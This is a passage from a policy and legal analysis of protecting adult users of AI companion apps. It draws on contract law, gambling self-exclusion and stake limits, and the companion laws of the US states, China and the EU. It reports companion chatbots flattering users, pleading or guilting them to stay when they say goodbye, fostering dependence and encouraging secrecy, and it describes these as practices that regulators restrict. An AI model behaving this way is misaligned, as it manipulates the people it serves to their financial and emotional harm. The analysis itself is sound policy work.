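Companies can also change the companion itself. Besides Replika's removal of erotic role-play, Lange describes how Character.AI tightened its content filters in 2023 and 2024, so that characters became evasive or refused subjects they used to discuss. In April 2025 an OpenAI update made ChatGPT noticeably more flattering, and the company reversed it within days.

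Lange calls this unilateral relationship revision power. The company can rewrite how the companion behaves from outside the relationship, where the user cannot hold it to account. People can confront a friend who turns cold, but a user who confronts a changed companion is talking to something that did not make the change. Lange compares this to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano supplies the words that Christian uses to woo Roxane. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, complaining to Christian would not reach Cyrano.

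Lange thinks it is wrong, unless weightier reasons justify it, to design a companion that encourages people to expect commitment from it while the company keeps this power. He does not think terms of service remove the problem. A financial adviser who spends months winning a client's trust cannot escape the resulting obligations by writing in the contract that none exist. Lange distinguishes companions from novels, whose authors also control characters readers love, because a novel does not answer its reader every night and remember what she said.

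This moral argument does not fit the American test well. A court would ask whether the company's right to change the service was unreasonable when the user signed up, and companies have good reason for such a right because they need it to fix faults. OpenAI used the same power to release the flattering version and to withdraw it. Striking out the clause might not help a monthly subscriber anyway, because refusing to enforce a term does not create a promise to keep the old personality.

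The "forever" plan is different because the company sold permanence. If it took $9,000 to keep the widower and his companion together but reserved the right to alter or end the companion whenever it liked, it was bound to deliver almost nothing. The clause reserving that right would be easy to call unreasonably favourable to the company. A judge could limit the clause so that the company could still make safety fixes but could not discontinue the companion and keep the money.

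Lange would go further than a court could, by requiring notice before changes that affect a companion's personality, a period in which users can opt out, independent review of major updates, and a way for users to take their conversation history elsewhere. He concedes that these measures would reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

### A weakness the product created

The Amadios were already old and had limited English when the bank manager arrived, but a companion app user may have had no particular weakness when they signed up. Teo, Porsdam Mann and Jurcys (2027), in *The Ethical and Legal Complexities of Regulating Companion AI Chatbots*, argue that the law usually protects people whose vulnerability it can identify in advance, such as people of a certain age, people with limited capacities (such as children), and people in certain situations (such as consumers buying goods). With companions,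 they write, vulnerability can emerge over months of conversation. Users may start looking after the chatbot's apparent needs to their own detriment, or come to depend on something that a company can alter or withdraw.

This exposes a gap in the American rule, which judges a contract as it stood when the parties made it. A healthy, sociable man of 50 who accepts OpenAI's terms today cannot easily claim, after two years of nightly conversations, that he had no meaningful choice at the start. He would do better to challenge a later purchase, since each one is a new contract. In Williams's case, the store's knowledge of her position was most obvious when it sold her the stereo, her last purchase, and that sale put everything she had already paid for at risk. A companion user who is asked to pay more or lose a feature may likewise feel that two years of shared history are at stake, although no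 clause creates that pressure.

The Australian doctrine is more flexible on timing because courts look at the whole course of dealing, but attachment may not count as a special disadvantage. In *Kakavas*, the High Court quoted with approval an appeal judge who said that Crown had no greater advantage over Kakavas than over any other gambler. A companion company could similarly argue that all its users become attached, so none is at a special disadvantage. The company would then be using the dependence its product creates as a defence. Justice Mason asked whether a person was at a disadvantage in relation to the other party, which suggests that the user should be compared with the company rather than with its other customers.

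There is a reasonable case against treating a user's attachment as a special disadvantage. Teo and colleagues point out that an intention to cause harm is hard to trace to the company, because a language model's output is partly unpredictable. They also acknowledge that many people find joy and meaning in these relationships. People grow fond of many good products, and a café regular may pay too much for coffee because she likes the staff. If fondness were a special disadvantage, companies would have to justify ordinary sales to contented adults.

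Who created the weakness should still matter. Drunkenness was on the judges' list of disabilities, and a publican who got a customer drunk before producing a contract would hardly have a better case because the customer had arrived sober. Lange makes a similar point about professionals. Doctors and lawyers owe special duties to people who come to them already vulnerable, so a company that produces the vulnerability should owe at least as much.

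A sensible rule would therefore let attachment count against enforcing a bargain when it seriously impaired the user's judgement about a particular purchase and the company used it to make the sale. A company that designed its product to create attachment should not be able to plead that it did not know its customers were attached. This rule would cover the widower's plan, but not his monthly subscription or a $15 rose that a devoted user buys for a companion.

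### Too late and too expensive

Even a good claim can take years. Williams bought her stereo in 1962, and in 1965 the appeal court sent her case back for more hearings. Kakavas sued in March 2007 and lost his final appeal in June 2013. He had $20.5 million at stake, enough to justify a lawsuit, but someone trying to recover $240 for a year's subscription will not spend six years in court, and probably would not sue even if the case took only an afternoon.

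Users could share the cost by suing together, but the Disney clause barred class actions as well as ordinary lawsuits. If a companion company uses such a clause, each user has to defeat it individually before anyone considers whether the companion treated them unfairly. A user who wins gets relief only from their own contract, and unless the ruling sets a precedent, the company can keep using the clause with everyone else. Many companies will find it cheaper to lose occasionally than to rewrite their terms.

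Cherry proposes a new kind of legal claim, abuse of contract, that would let customers sue companies over overreaching online terms. No contract could waive this claim, and it would give companies a reason to remove such terms before anyone complained. But it would not cover the widower's plan, because his main complaint is about how the company sold it.

Judges in both countries saw limits on what they could do without legislation. The lower court that felt unable to help Williams asked Congress to consider a law against such contracts. The trial judge in *Kakavas* said that without a statute, a casino has "no general duty" to protect gamblers from themselves.

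## What does gambling regulation show about protecting adults from a legal product?

Several countries impose duties to protect gamblers through law or gambling licences, and their record is the best available guide to how limits on AI companions might work. Most adults who gamble come to little harm, but a minority lose their savings, marriages or lives. The House of Lords Liaison Committee's *Gambling Harm—Time for Action* (2026) puts the number of adults in Great Britain with a gambling problem at between 1.0 and 1.5 million. It also found that the industry relies heavily on a small proportion of higher-spending customers, so a firm may earn most from the people it is supposed to protect.

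### Asking to be shut out

Self-exclusion lets people ask in advance to be barred from a product, and the bar holds even if they later change their mind. Britain's scheme for online gambling is GAMSTOP, a free register that opened in 2018. People give their personal details and choose to be barred for six months, a year or five years. Every licensed gambling site must check its customers against the register and turn away anyone on it, and nobody can cancel before the chosen period ends.

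In mid-2026, Gamstop (2026) counted 614,738 people on its self-exclusion register, more than half of them on five-year exclusions. Since December 2024 people have also been able to choose a five-year exclusion that renews automatically, which Briggs (2026) describes as the equivalent of a lifetime block. By the end of 2025, more than half of those choosing five years took that option, according to Focus Gaming News' *Sharp rise in gambling self-exclusions among younger people in the UK*. Many adults evidently want a block that they cannot lift themselves.

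Self-exclusion is the easiest gambling control to defend because a site that refuses a gambler's bet is following his own earlier instructions, even though it overrides what he wants at that moment. Mill objected to the slave contract because the slave gives up all later choices, whereas a gambler who self-excludes gives up one activity for a period he chose. By Feinberg's test, a decision he made calmly is also more voluntary than one he makes while trying to win back his rent. The newsletter of Gamstop, a self-exclusion scheme, describes a woman called Deb who joined after a suicide attempt, then tried to get round her exclusion and failed. She renewed it as soon as her five years were up.

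Not everyone will be as grateful as Deb, and countries differ on how firmly they hold people to a request to be excluded from gambling. Australia's register, BetStop, lets some people leave early. *BetStop* (2026), from the communications regulator ACMA, reports that 65,430 people had registered by June 2026 and 40,160 were still excluded. The other 25,270 had either finished their term or cancelled it, but the figures do not separate the two groups.

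In a 2024 evaluation of GAMSTOP by the research company Ipsos, 75% of the users surveyed had stopped gambling online, and almost half had stopped gambling altogether (SBC News, *GAMSTOP scores 75% success rate amid changing UK landscape*, 2025). Users also said that gambling was doing less damage to their finances, relationships and health (Gamstop, 2024). These results are encouraging, but some users would have stopped anyway, because people who join have already decided to change (55% said they wanted to stop online gambling altogether). Ipsos had no comparison group of similar gamblers outside the register to show how many.

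Some people also keep gambling after excluding themselves. Focus Gaming News' *10% of Gamstop users turn to unlicensed operators during self-exclusion* describes an earlier survey in which 471 of 1,703 users still gambled. About 200 used unlicensed sites, and 300 gambled in person, which GAMSTOP does not prevent because it covers only online gambling. Betting shops have their own exclusion schemes, which depend on staff recognising a customer. In Parallel Parliament's *Gambling Advertising Debate* (2026), the MP Alex Ballinger described a man in Portsmouth who lost everything he had saved after excluding himself, because several betting shops failed to apply the ban. GAMSTOP does not cover all online gambling either. *Coroner Urges National Lottery To Join GAMSTOP* (2026) reports that after a gambling-related death, a coroner asked the regulator to bring the lottery's draw games into the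 scheme.

Unlicensed sites are the harder problem because some advertise themselves as "non-Gamstop casinos". In the later evaluation, 8% of GAMSTOP users had bet with unlicensed operators, according to SBC News' *Gamstop finds nearly one-tenth of self-excluded gamblers use black market* (2025). When researchers asked 100 people who used such sites, 67% said they did so to get around GAMSTOP. Both figures can be right, since few people on the register bet on unlicensed sites, but those who do make up a large share of the sites' customers.

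Britain's gambling regulator, the Gambling Commission, has also studied bank payments to illegal sites. *UKGC Study* (2026) reports that 91% of people who paid such sites repeatedly also used licensed ones. Forty-five per cent scored at least 8 on a standard questionnaire, the usual threshold for problem gambling. Licensed firms could therefore reach most of these customers, but refusing them may not stop them from gambling.

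### When the bookmaker forgets

In 2006 Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer from the north-east of England, was betting heavily by telephone with the bookmaker William Hill and asked it to exclude him. A member of staff told him that the firm would bar him for six months, but it did not. He lost about £2 million over the following months, including £347,000 on a single bet that the United States would win golf's Ryder Cup.

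Calvert sued, and in 2008 a High Court judge rejected his broadest argument, that a bookmaker owes a duty of care to any customer it knows to be a problem gambler. The judge did accept that by agreeing to exclude Calvert, William Hill had taken on a duty to do so with reasonable care, and that it had broken that duty. But Calvert recovered nothing, because the judge found that he would have ruined himself with other bookmakers anyway, though perhaps more slowly. The Court of Appeal upheld the decision in *Calvert v William Hill* later that year.

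The case helps users of AI companions more than its result suggests. Kakavas lost partly because he could not prove what the casino knew about his state of mind. A customer who has asked a firm to lock him out doesn't have to prove this knowledge, because the firm takes on a duty when it agrees to his request. If a companion app offered a lock on purchases and the lock failed, a British court would have a precedent for holding the company responsible.

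The defence that saved William Hill might also be weaker for a companion company. Bookmakers offer similar odds, so a gambler turned away by one can bet with another. But if a man spent $3,000 on his companion in a month when the app had promised to block purchases, he probably would not have spent it on an unfamiliar companion in a rival app. He would find it much harder to recover damages for lost sleep or a neglected marriage, because negligence law compensates financial loss and physical injury more readily than disappointment with one's own habits.

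### Caps for everyone

Self-exclusion only helps people who ask for it. Other rules apply to every customer, including those who gamble happily within their means.

| Rule | Limit | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-odds betting machines, Britain (April 2019) | £2 a spin, down from £100 | Any number of spins |
| Credit-card ban, Britain (April 2020) | No gambling by credit card, apart from some lottery tickets bought in shops | Savings, and money borrowed in other ways |
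| Online slots, Britain (April and May 2025) | £5 a spin, or £2 for ages 18 to 24 | Any number of spins |
| Loss limit, Norway's state gambling company | 20,000 kroner a month, roughly £1,500 | Foreign sites |
| Deposit limit, Germany (July 2021) | €1,000 a month across all licensed sites | Higher limits for customers who prove they can afford them |

Fixed-odds machines are the touch-screen roulette terminals in British betting shops, where a customer could once stake £100 every 20 seconds. The online rule also caps the stake on each game. Under the Gambling Commission's *Online slots stake limit guidance*, a site must also leave at least 2.5 seconds between the start of one game and the next. These rules slow losses but don't limit their total. At £5 a game and 24 games a minute, an adult of 25 or over can still stake £120 a minute, or £7,200 an hour. On a game that pays back 95% of stakes,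 the player would lose an average of £360 in that hour.

The separate limit for young adults is unusual, because the law seldom divides adults by age. In *A maximum stake limit for online slots games in Great Britain*, the UK government justified it by citing higher rates of gambling harm among people aged 18 to 24 and their possibly greater tolerance for risk. A legislature could also set a separate limit for young adults on AI companions, which adults under 30 are more likely than older adults to use for emotional support. But there is no comparable evidence that companions do more harm to young adults.

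The Gambling Commission's *Market overview* (2026) compares online slots play in January to March 2026 with the same months of 2025, just before the slots cap took effect. Players lost £773 million on slots at the largest online firms, 12% more than a year earlier. The number of active accounts rose by only 6%, so the average account lost about 6% more. The loss per session fell from £4.01 to £3.82, and the share of sessions lasting over an hour fell from 5.9% to 4.4%. But some firms had changed how they count sessions, which could explain part of both falls.

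The cap may still have worked despite that average, because the few people who used to stake £20 or £50 a spin could be losing less while many others lose a little more. The average does show that the cap did not shrink the business. Online casino revenue rose by 14.8% to £5.7 billion over the whole financial year, according to *UK Gambling Yield Hit a Record £17.5bn* (Tupikova, 2026). The Commission and the government have asked the National Centre for Social Research to evaluate the slots limit along with other recent measures, and Sutcliffe promised in *Evaluation update* (2026) that a report would come by the end of 2026.

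The credit-card ban has the simpler purpose of stopping people from gambling with money they do not have. Before introducing it, the Commission found that 22% of people who gambled online by credit card were problem gamblers. The ban hardly affects people who can afford to bet, because they can use a debit card.

Norway goes furthest, requiring everyone who gambles with the state company to use a player card that tracks their losses and blocks them when they reach a limit. In *Deep technologies for responsible gambling*, Cardoso, Barroso and colleagues (2026) say this seems to have lowered rates of problem gambling. It is hard to credit the limits alone, since Norway also removed privately run slot machines from shops and cafés in 2007 and gives the state company a near-monopoly. Germany applies its deposit limit across competing private firms, which requires a central database of each customer's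 deposits. Cardoso and colleagues found that most countries offer only voluntary deposit limits and timers, and rarely enforce them or check whether they work.

### Checking the biggest spenders

Britain is now trying to identify gambling customers who are already in financial trouble. The first step was a light check of public records, such as court judgments for debt. According to the law firm Wiggin, gambling companies had to run this check from August 2024 on customers who deposited more than £500 in a month, and from February 2025 on those who deposited more than £150. The regulator's early review found no unintended consequences for most companies, but it covered only the £500 threshold, according to Focus Gaming News' *Financial checks caused no unintended consequences for most operators, Gambling Commission says*.

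Under the Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026), credit reference agencies will also tell a gambling firm whether a high-spending customer has defaults, serious arrears or a debt management plan. In the first stage, this will apply to most customers only when their deposits minus withdrawals exceed £5,000 in 24 hours. The final thresholds will be £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days, and £750 or £2,000 over the same periods for people under 25. In a pilot, the agencies could assess 97% of customers above the thresholds without asking for documents. High spenders were two to four times as likely as the wider population to have a debt management plan, and two to five times as likely to have defaulted in the past year.

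The consequences are mild when the check finds a problem. Rhodes (2026), in *Financial risk assessments update*, explains that the firm will weigh the result against everything else it knows, and might then send less marketing or help the customer set a deposit limit. At first, the Commission won't penalise firms for failing to act on a result. It is worried that heavy-handed action would push people to illegal sites, and it says that current demands for bank statements and payslips already risk this. The checks have not started yet. In November, Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups*, reported that the Commission would confirm the timetable at the end of the year.

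### Why most of the people a test flags are fine

There is a good statistical reason for doing so little with the results of such a careful system. Suppose that a companion app has 1,000,000 adult users, that 1% of them are dependent on it, and that the company has a test that catches 80% of dependent users and clears 90% of everyone else. These figures are invented, since nobody knows the real rate of dependence, but a test this accurate would be a good one.

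| | Dependent | Not dependent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 8,000 | 99,000 | 107,000 |
| Cleared by the test | 2,000 | 891,000 | 893,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 990,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 8,000 of the 107,000 people flagged, or about 7%, are dependent. The test wrongly flags only one in ten contented users, but there are so many of them that the wrong flags far outnumber the correct ones.

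If the law made the company lock out everyone the test flagged, it would shut out about twelve contented adults for each dependent one and miss 2,000 dependent users. If the company instead offered a limit to everyone flagged, the 99,000 contented adults among them could decline it with a tap. If any user could set a limit without being flagged, the 2,000 dependent users the test missed could also protect themselves. However, some dependent users will decline an optional limit, and they may be the ones in the worst trouble.

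Even a test that cleared 99% of contented users instead of 90% would be wrong about more than half of the people it flagged. Testing only a group where the problem is more common would help about as much. If 10% of the users tested were dependent, the original test would be right about nearly half of those it flagged. The British thresholds narrow the group in this way, and less than 3% of gambling accounts will need an assessment once the scheme is fully running.

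Gambling regulators can also identify harm more easily than a companion company could. Twelve missed mortgage payments appear on a credit file and mean much the same for everybody. Hours spent with a chatbot mean different things for different users, so a company that wanted to tell dependent users from contented ones would have to study their private conversations.

### What could carry over to companions

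Pat Pataranutaporn and Robert Mahari, researchers who worked together at the MIT Media Lab, make the strongest case for treating AI companions as a danger comparable to gambling. In *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, they argue that AI can use the charm of all human culture on a single user while also submitting to whatever that user wants. They doubt that anyone can meaningfully consent to such a relationship, "especially when for many the alternative is nothing at all".

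The last point can also be used against restriction. If a widower has no alternative to his companion, that is a reason to worry about him, but taking the companion away would leave him with nothing. Experiments on companions have found extra minutes of conversation and some signs of unwanted attachment, which falls well short of showing that consent is an illusion. Mahari is more tentative in *Robert Mahari on Addictive Intelligence, Digital Attachment Disorders, and Other AI-related Concerns* (Frazier, Mahari and Patja, 2024). He opposes a blanket ban, says he has no firm answers, and points out that one person's addiction to a companion does little direct harm to others. He prefers "regulation by design", which means building protection into the product. His example is Elisha Otis's lift, which had a ratchet that caught the car if the rope broke.

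The mildest measure would be a break reminder. Mahari compares notices that a chatbot is an AI to the gruesome pictures on cigarette packets, and is unsure that they would work. Gambling offers a more promising model. Tupikova (2026), in *Gambling Commission Sets Limits for New Gaming Machines From June 2027*, reports that new machines will have to display how much the player has won or lost overall, which gamblers easily lose track of. A companion app could likewise tell its user that he has talked to it for 41 hours this month. That total may be new to him, whereas he already knows that the app is software.

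Night limits on companion apps resemble the time limits on Norwegian player cards. A compulsory curfew would be crude, because it would also restrict nurses coming off a late shift and people whose grief is worst at two in the morning. A limit that users set for themselves would avoid this, but it has to hold when they want to break it. British gambling sites make customers wait 24 hours before a higher deposit limit takes effect, while a lower one applies at once. An app could likewise apply an earlier bedtime at once and make users wait a day for a later one.

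A user-set lock would go further and work like GAMSTOP, the national self-exclusion register for online gambling. Someone might block purchases for a year, or romantic conversation for a month, and the company would have to refuse any request to lift the lock early. The register would be difficult to copy, though. GAMSTOP works because gambling sites have to verify their customers' identities and can lose their licences if they ignore it. Companion apps often need only an email address. Many people also use the same chatbot for companionship and work, so a lock would have to apply to particular kinds of conversation rather than the whole account.

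Self-exclusion may also need human support. Britain's TalkBanStop scheme combines GAMSTOP with software that blocks gambling sites and a helpline. GamCare's *Talk Ban Stop Evaluation Report* (2026) concludes that the combination is working, although public understanding of it remains weak. A helpline would matter more for companion users, since people who shut themselves out of their only regular conversation will need someone else to talk to.

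Gambling law offers the closest parallel for a ban on exit pressure, the guilt and teasing hints that some companions use when a user says goodbye. The new British machine rules also forbid "turbo" play and "slam-stop" buttons, which let a player speed up the game or halt the reels early. Regulators can remove such features without testing anyone for addiction. Ayelet Gordon-Tapiero, of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, would reach a similar result through the courts by having product-liability law treat harmful algorithms in companions as design defects, as reported in *Addictive by Design?* (Steigman, 2026). Users could then claim damages, which a ban enforced by a regulator might not allow, but only after they had been injured.

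Some gambling spending rules would work better than others for AI companions. The widower's $9,000 "forever" plan would have triggered a British financial risk assessment, even at the first-stage threshold, but he has savings and no debts, so the assessment would have found nothing wrong. A ban on credit cards would not have helped him either. A German-style monthly cap would have stopped the sale, or at least made the company ask whether he could afford it. If the man who spent $10,000 on a virtual girlfriend spread that over two years, he paid about $400 a month, too little to trigger the assessment but enough for the lighter check at £150.

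### Where the comparison breaks down

Gambling regulators measure harm in money. Deposits, stakes and losses are easy to count, and almost every gambler would rather lose less. A companion user who pays $20 a month loses no more money by talking for six hours than for ten minutes. A cap on hours would limit something that may be good for one user and bad for another. Mahari points out that a company relying on subscriptions would, if anything, prefer customers to renew and then use the service as little as possible, because heavy use costs it more to provide. The incentive to prolong conversations comes mainly from advertising and paid extras.

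Companions are also harder to replace. A gambler turned away by one casino can play the same game at another and is unlikely to miss the first. Companion users value a particular character and a shared history, and some have grieved as though someone had died when companies removed or altered their companions. A lock modelled too closely on GAMSTOP could cause the same grief. A five-year exclusion is sensible for a gambler who has lost his house, but a companion user who wants to sleep better may need only a few weeks. During the exclusion, the company should keep the companion and its memory intact so that the user does not fear he has deleted a friend.

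Stopping a gambler from placing a bet at three in the morning makes him safer, but locking someone out of an AI companion at that hour could cut him off when he was about to tell it that he wanted to die. Any lock on companions would need an exception for emergencies, or at least a screen that connects the user to a person who can help.

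## What do existing companion laws restrict, and for whom?

The most common protection in American law on AI companions is a referral to someone who can help. By September 2026 twelve states had passed companion laws, all of which require companies to respond when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Otherwise, the laws mostly require notices for adults. Rules on how a companion may behave towards its user mainly protect people under 18, although New York has written one that will also change what some adults receive.

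### What every adult gets

New York's law took effect first, on 5 November 2025. New York State's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025) makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis line. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) also requires the company to tell users that they are not communicating with a human, at the start of each conversation (though once a day is enough) and at least every three hours while it lasts. Both rules apply to users of all ages, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*.

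In New York, the widower's app would have to remind him every evening that it is software. He already knows this, so the notice does him little good, but it takes only a second to read.

New York State's companion law may not cover the chatbots that many adults use for emotional support. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700* defines a companion as a system that is designed to simulate a sustained human relationship and that remembers earlier conversations, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. It exempts any system "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help. Most people who turn to AI for emotional support use general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI could argue is exempt.

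California's law, SB 243, covers more chatbots but gives adults less protection. California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) applies to chatbots that can meet someone's social needs over repeated conversations, whatever the company designed them for, with exceptions for things like customer service and video games. A company has to tell an adult that the chatbot is artificial only if a reasonable person would otherwise take it for a human, so a widower whose app advertises itself as AI would probably never see the notice. Companies must also have and publish a crisis protocol and, from July 2027, report every year how often they referred users to crisis services.

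California also lets anyone injured by a violation of these duties sue for their losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, and recover legal fees. That makes small claims worth bringing, which is rarely true of claims for undue influence or unconscionability. But users can sue only over the duties in the law, so an adult might have a claim if his companion failed to refer him to a crisis line, but not if it begged him every night to stay.

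According to a committee analysis from the California Assembly, an earlier version of the bill would have made companies take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving users unpredictable rewards, the technique that makes slot machines hard to leave. It would also have required regular outside audits. Both duties would have affected the companions that adults use, but legislators removed them before the bill passed.

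### What only minors get

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares twelve state laws, nine of which take effect in 2027. Every law requires companies to disclose that the user is talking to an AI and to have a crisis protocol. Some states extend the protocol to eating disorders, violence against others or severe emotional crises, and Oregon requires companies to draw on clinical expertise when a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after a referral. Washington forbids chatbots to claim to be human to any user, while several other states forbid this only with minors. Several states also forbid chatbots to pose as licensed professionals such as therapists.

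Ten of the twelve laws add protections for minors. Companies generally have to take reasonable measures to block sexual content, avoid rewards that keep a child talking, and prevent emotional manipulation and dependency. Parents usually get some control over privacy settings and screen time. Connecticut is stricter and forbids offering a minor any companion that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions.

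The research on manipulation does not support drawing the line at 18. In De Freitas and colleagues' experiments, adults who said goodbye to a companion stayed longer when it pleaded or hinted at a secret. Legislators have banned emotional manipulation of minors, whom the experiments did not test, but still allow it for adults. Respect for adults' choices does not explain the difference, because a rule against pressuring users who say goodnight takes away nothing they chose.

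### New York's twelve barred features

New York went much further on 28 October 2026, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed a law that takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) describes it as a ban on a dozen kinds of "unsafe" feature, which *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets out. The examples in the table are invented.

| Barred feature | Example of what it would rule out |
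|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is human, alive or has emotions | "I was lonely while you were out" |
| Claiming a personal or professional relationship, or authority over the user | Acting as a girlfriend or a coach |
| Giving personal opinions or making emotional appeals | Naming a favourite film, or pleading with the user to stay |
| Flattery or sycophancy | Praising a dull poem |
| Unprompted questions or remarks about the user's feelings | "You seem sad tonight" |
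| Using health or personal details from an earlier session or more than 12 hours ago | Remembering that the user's wife died |
| Deceiving minors about its mechanical, non-sentient nature | Claiming to be conscious |
| Any other simulation of companionship, or deception of minors, that the attorney general adds by regulation | Not yet known |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug and alcohol abuse | Tips on hiding an eating disorder |
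| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of professional help | "Don't tell your daughter about us" |
| Putting engagement ahead of safety guardrails | Prolonging a chat instead of showing a crisis line |
| Sexually explicit content | Erotic role-play |

The first six rows nearly describe an AI companion. New York's 2025 law uses unprompted emotional questions to define a companion, and the new law classes those questions as unsafe.

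S9051B is a law about children, but its age checks also affect adults. A company may offer these features only if it does not know that the user is a minor and has used an approved method to determine that the user is an adult. It cannot rely on a user's statement that they are an adult, although it may accept a user's statement that they are a minor. Until the company has checked, it must give a 70-year-old the same chatbot as a 12-year-old. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, by the consultant Markus Brinsa (2026), makes the same point.

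The widower cannot waive this rule either, because S9051B voids any contract term that waives liability under the law or shifts it to the user. He cannot tick a box accepting the risks in place of an age check. The law therefore does limit the consent of unchecked adults, though only lightly. Companies must offer more than one way to check age, including at least one that either does not require a government document or keeps the user anonymous to the company, and they must delete the information afterwards. A 70-year-old should pass easily and then get his companion back. A 19-year-old may find the check more of a nuisance, and whether any such check is acceptable also depends on privacy and free speech.

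The law also covers far more products than its title suggests. It applies to generative AI with a conversational interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", which includes ChatGPT. A homework or coding assistant is exempt only if it cannot answer questions on other subjects. In *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, the Business Council of New York State objected that the definition in an earlier version covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface.

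Adults who use a chatbot for practical purposes could therefore notice the change too. Brinsa relays an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection non-profit, in which a child mentions a peanut allergy and asks the next day about a chocolate bar. The chatbot might not be allowed to use what it learned the day before. The same would apply to an adult who had never proved his age, told the chatbot he had diabetes, and asked for a recipe the next day.

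Some companies may find it simpler to give everyone the restricted version. S9051B applies to features that produce a barred output "at any point" in a conversation, and a court can impose a penalty of up to $25,000 per violation and order the company to pay damages and destroy data. A company with a few hundred customers in New York might decide that age checks aren't worthwhile. A large company that already estimates its users' ages has less reason to make its product less warm for everyone, since it can still sell the warmer version to verified adults.

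Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that new users given a less warm chatbot would probably come to little harm. But existing users could lose a companion they already have. If companies switch New Yorkers to the restricted version on 1 January without warning, they could cause the kind of distress that followed Replika's changes in 2023. The law does not require companies to notify users whose companions change.

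Australia requires age checks for a narrower purpose. Under industry codes that its eSafety Commissioner registered in 2025 and that have applied since March 2026, providers of companion chatbots that can produce sexual content or material on self-harm must confirm that a user is an adult before showing it to them. An adult who declines the check loses access to that material, but the codes don't stop the chatbot from being affectionate or remembering personal details.

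### China's rules on dependence

China directly protects adults from manipulation. Five government bodies issued its Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services on 10 April 2026, and the measures came into force on 15 July. They cover services that imitate a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not customer service, work assistants or education.

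The full text, translated by the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), contains several rules that no American state applies to adults in general. Companies may not induce emotional dependence or addiction by catering excessively to users in a way that damages their real relationships. They may not use psychological manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests, which seems to describe the sale of the $9,000 "forever" plan. They also may not make replacing social contact an aim of the service.

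Article 19 requires companies to give users an easy way to leave and to stop promptly when asked, and bars them from obstructing the exit by continuing the conversation. These rules would cover nearly every tactic in the farewell experiments, and a regulator could check compliance by repeating De Freitas and colleagues' test. Article 20 requires companies to give advance notice, where possible, before closing a service, but not before changing a companion's personality.

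Other provisions resemble the American notices. Users get a time reminder after every two hours of continuous use, and those who show signs of dependence get a pop-up notice that the content comes from an AI.

The rules on emergencies are harder to reconcile with an adult's right to run his own life. Users must supply information such as an emergency contact. If a company finds that someone is in immediate danger of suicide, or has suffered or is about to suffer a serious financial loss, it has to intervene and tell that contact. Few people would object in the case of suicide. But if the widower had named his daughter, the company might have to break his confidence and tell her about his money troubles, even if he understood exactly what he was doing with his savings and didn't want her to know.

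China's final rules are less restrictive for older users than the draft. The draft was released for public comment in December 2025, according to the Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (2026). It would have barred services from simulating an elderly user's relatives or personal relationships, so a widower could not have had a companion modelled on his late wife. The final Article 15 calls only for guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings and prompt answers to older users' questions and requests for help. Minors, by contrast, may not have virtual partners or relatives.

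Yang (2026), in *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI*, describes the kind of person Article 15 concerns. Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher with diabetes, has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years and has asked her phone's assistant whether she can eat sweet potatoes for breakfast. She seems capable of deciding whether to keep using these devices, and the final rules leave that decision to her.

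Chinese scholars disagree about how the law should set its limits. Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the measures for sorting vulnerable people by a single standard and would add users' mental condition. Their standard would cover a grieving man of 45, whom age-based rules overlook, but the company would have to infer his grief from his private conversations. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, compares China's draft with the New York and California laws. Xin argues that American law lets users decide what kind of relationship to have and intervenes only in extreme cases such as suicide, whereas China treats users as vulnerable and artificial intimacy as a matter for society.

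China's measures forbid pornographic content and anything contrary to "socialist core values", with no exception for consenting adults. Adults can also lose products they like. When the rules came into force, Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reported that three major platforms, Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, had recently suspended their AI agent features, but did not attribute the suspensions to the rules.

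The fines under China's rules are modest. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the largest at about $30,000, for violations that damage someone's life or health. The power to order a company to stop providing the service matters more.

### Europe's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, also protects adults. It bans AI systems that use purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. It also bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, if significant harm is likely. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever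 is higher.

These fines are far larger than China's, but the ban is much harder to break. A companion that keeps someone talking for another 80 seconds has not caused significant harm. The sale of the "forever" plan might have, since it took three-quarters of the widower's savings. Article 5 covers a system with a manipulative effect even if the company did not intend it. The rule on vulnerability would help him only if his age or social situation made him vulnerable. It does not list grief or an attachment that the product created.

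### Using older laws

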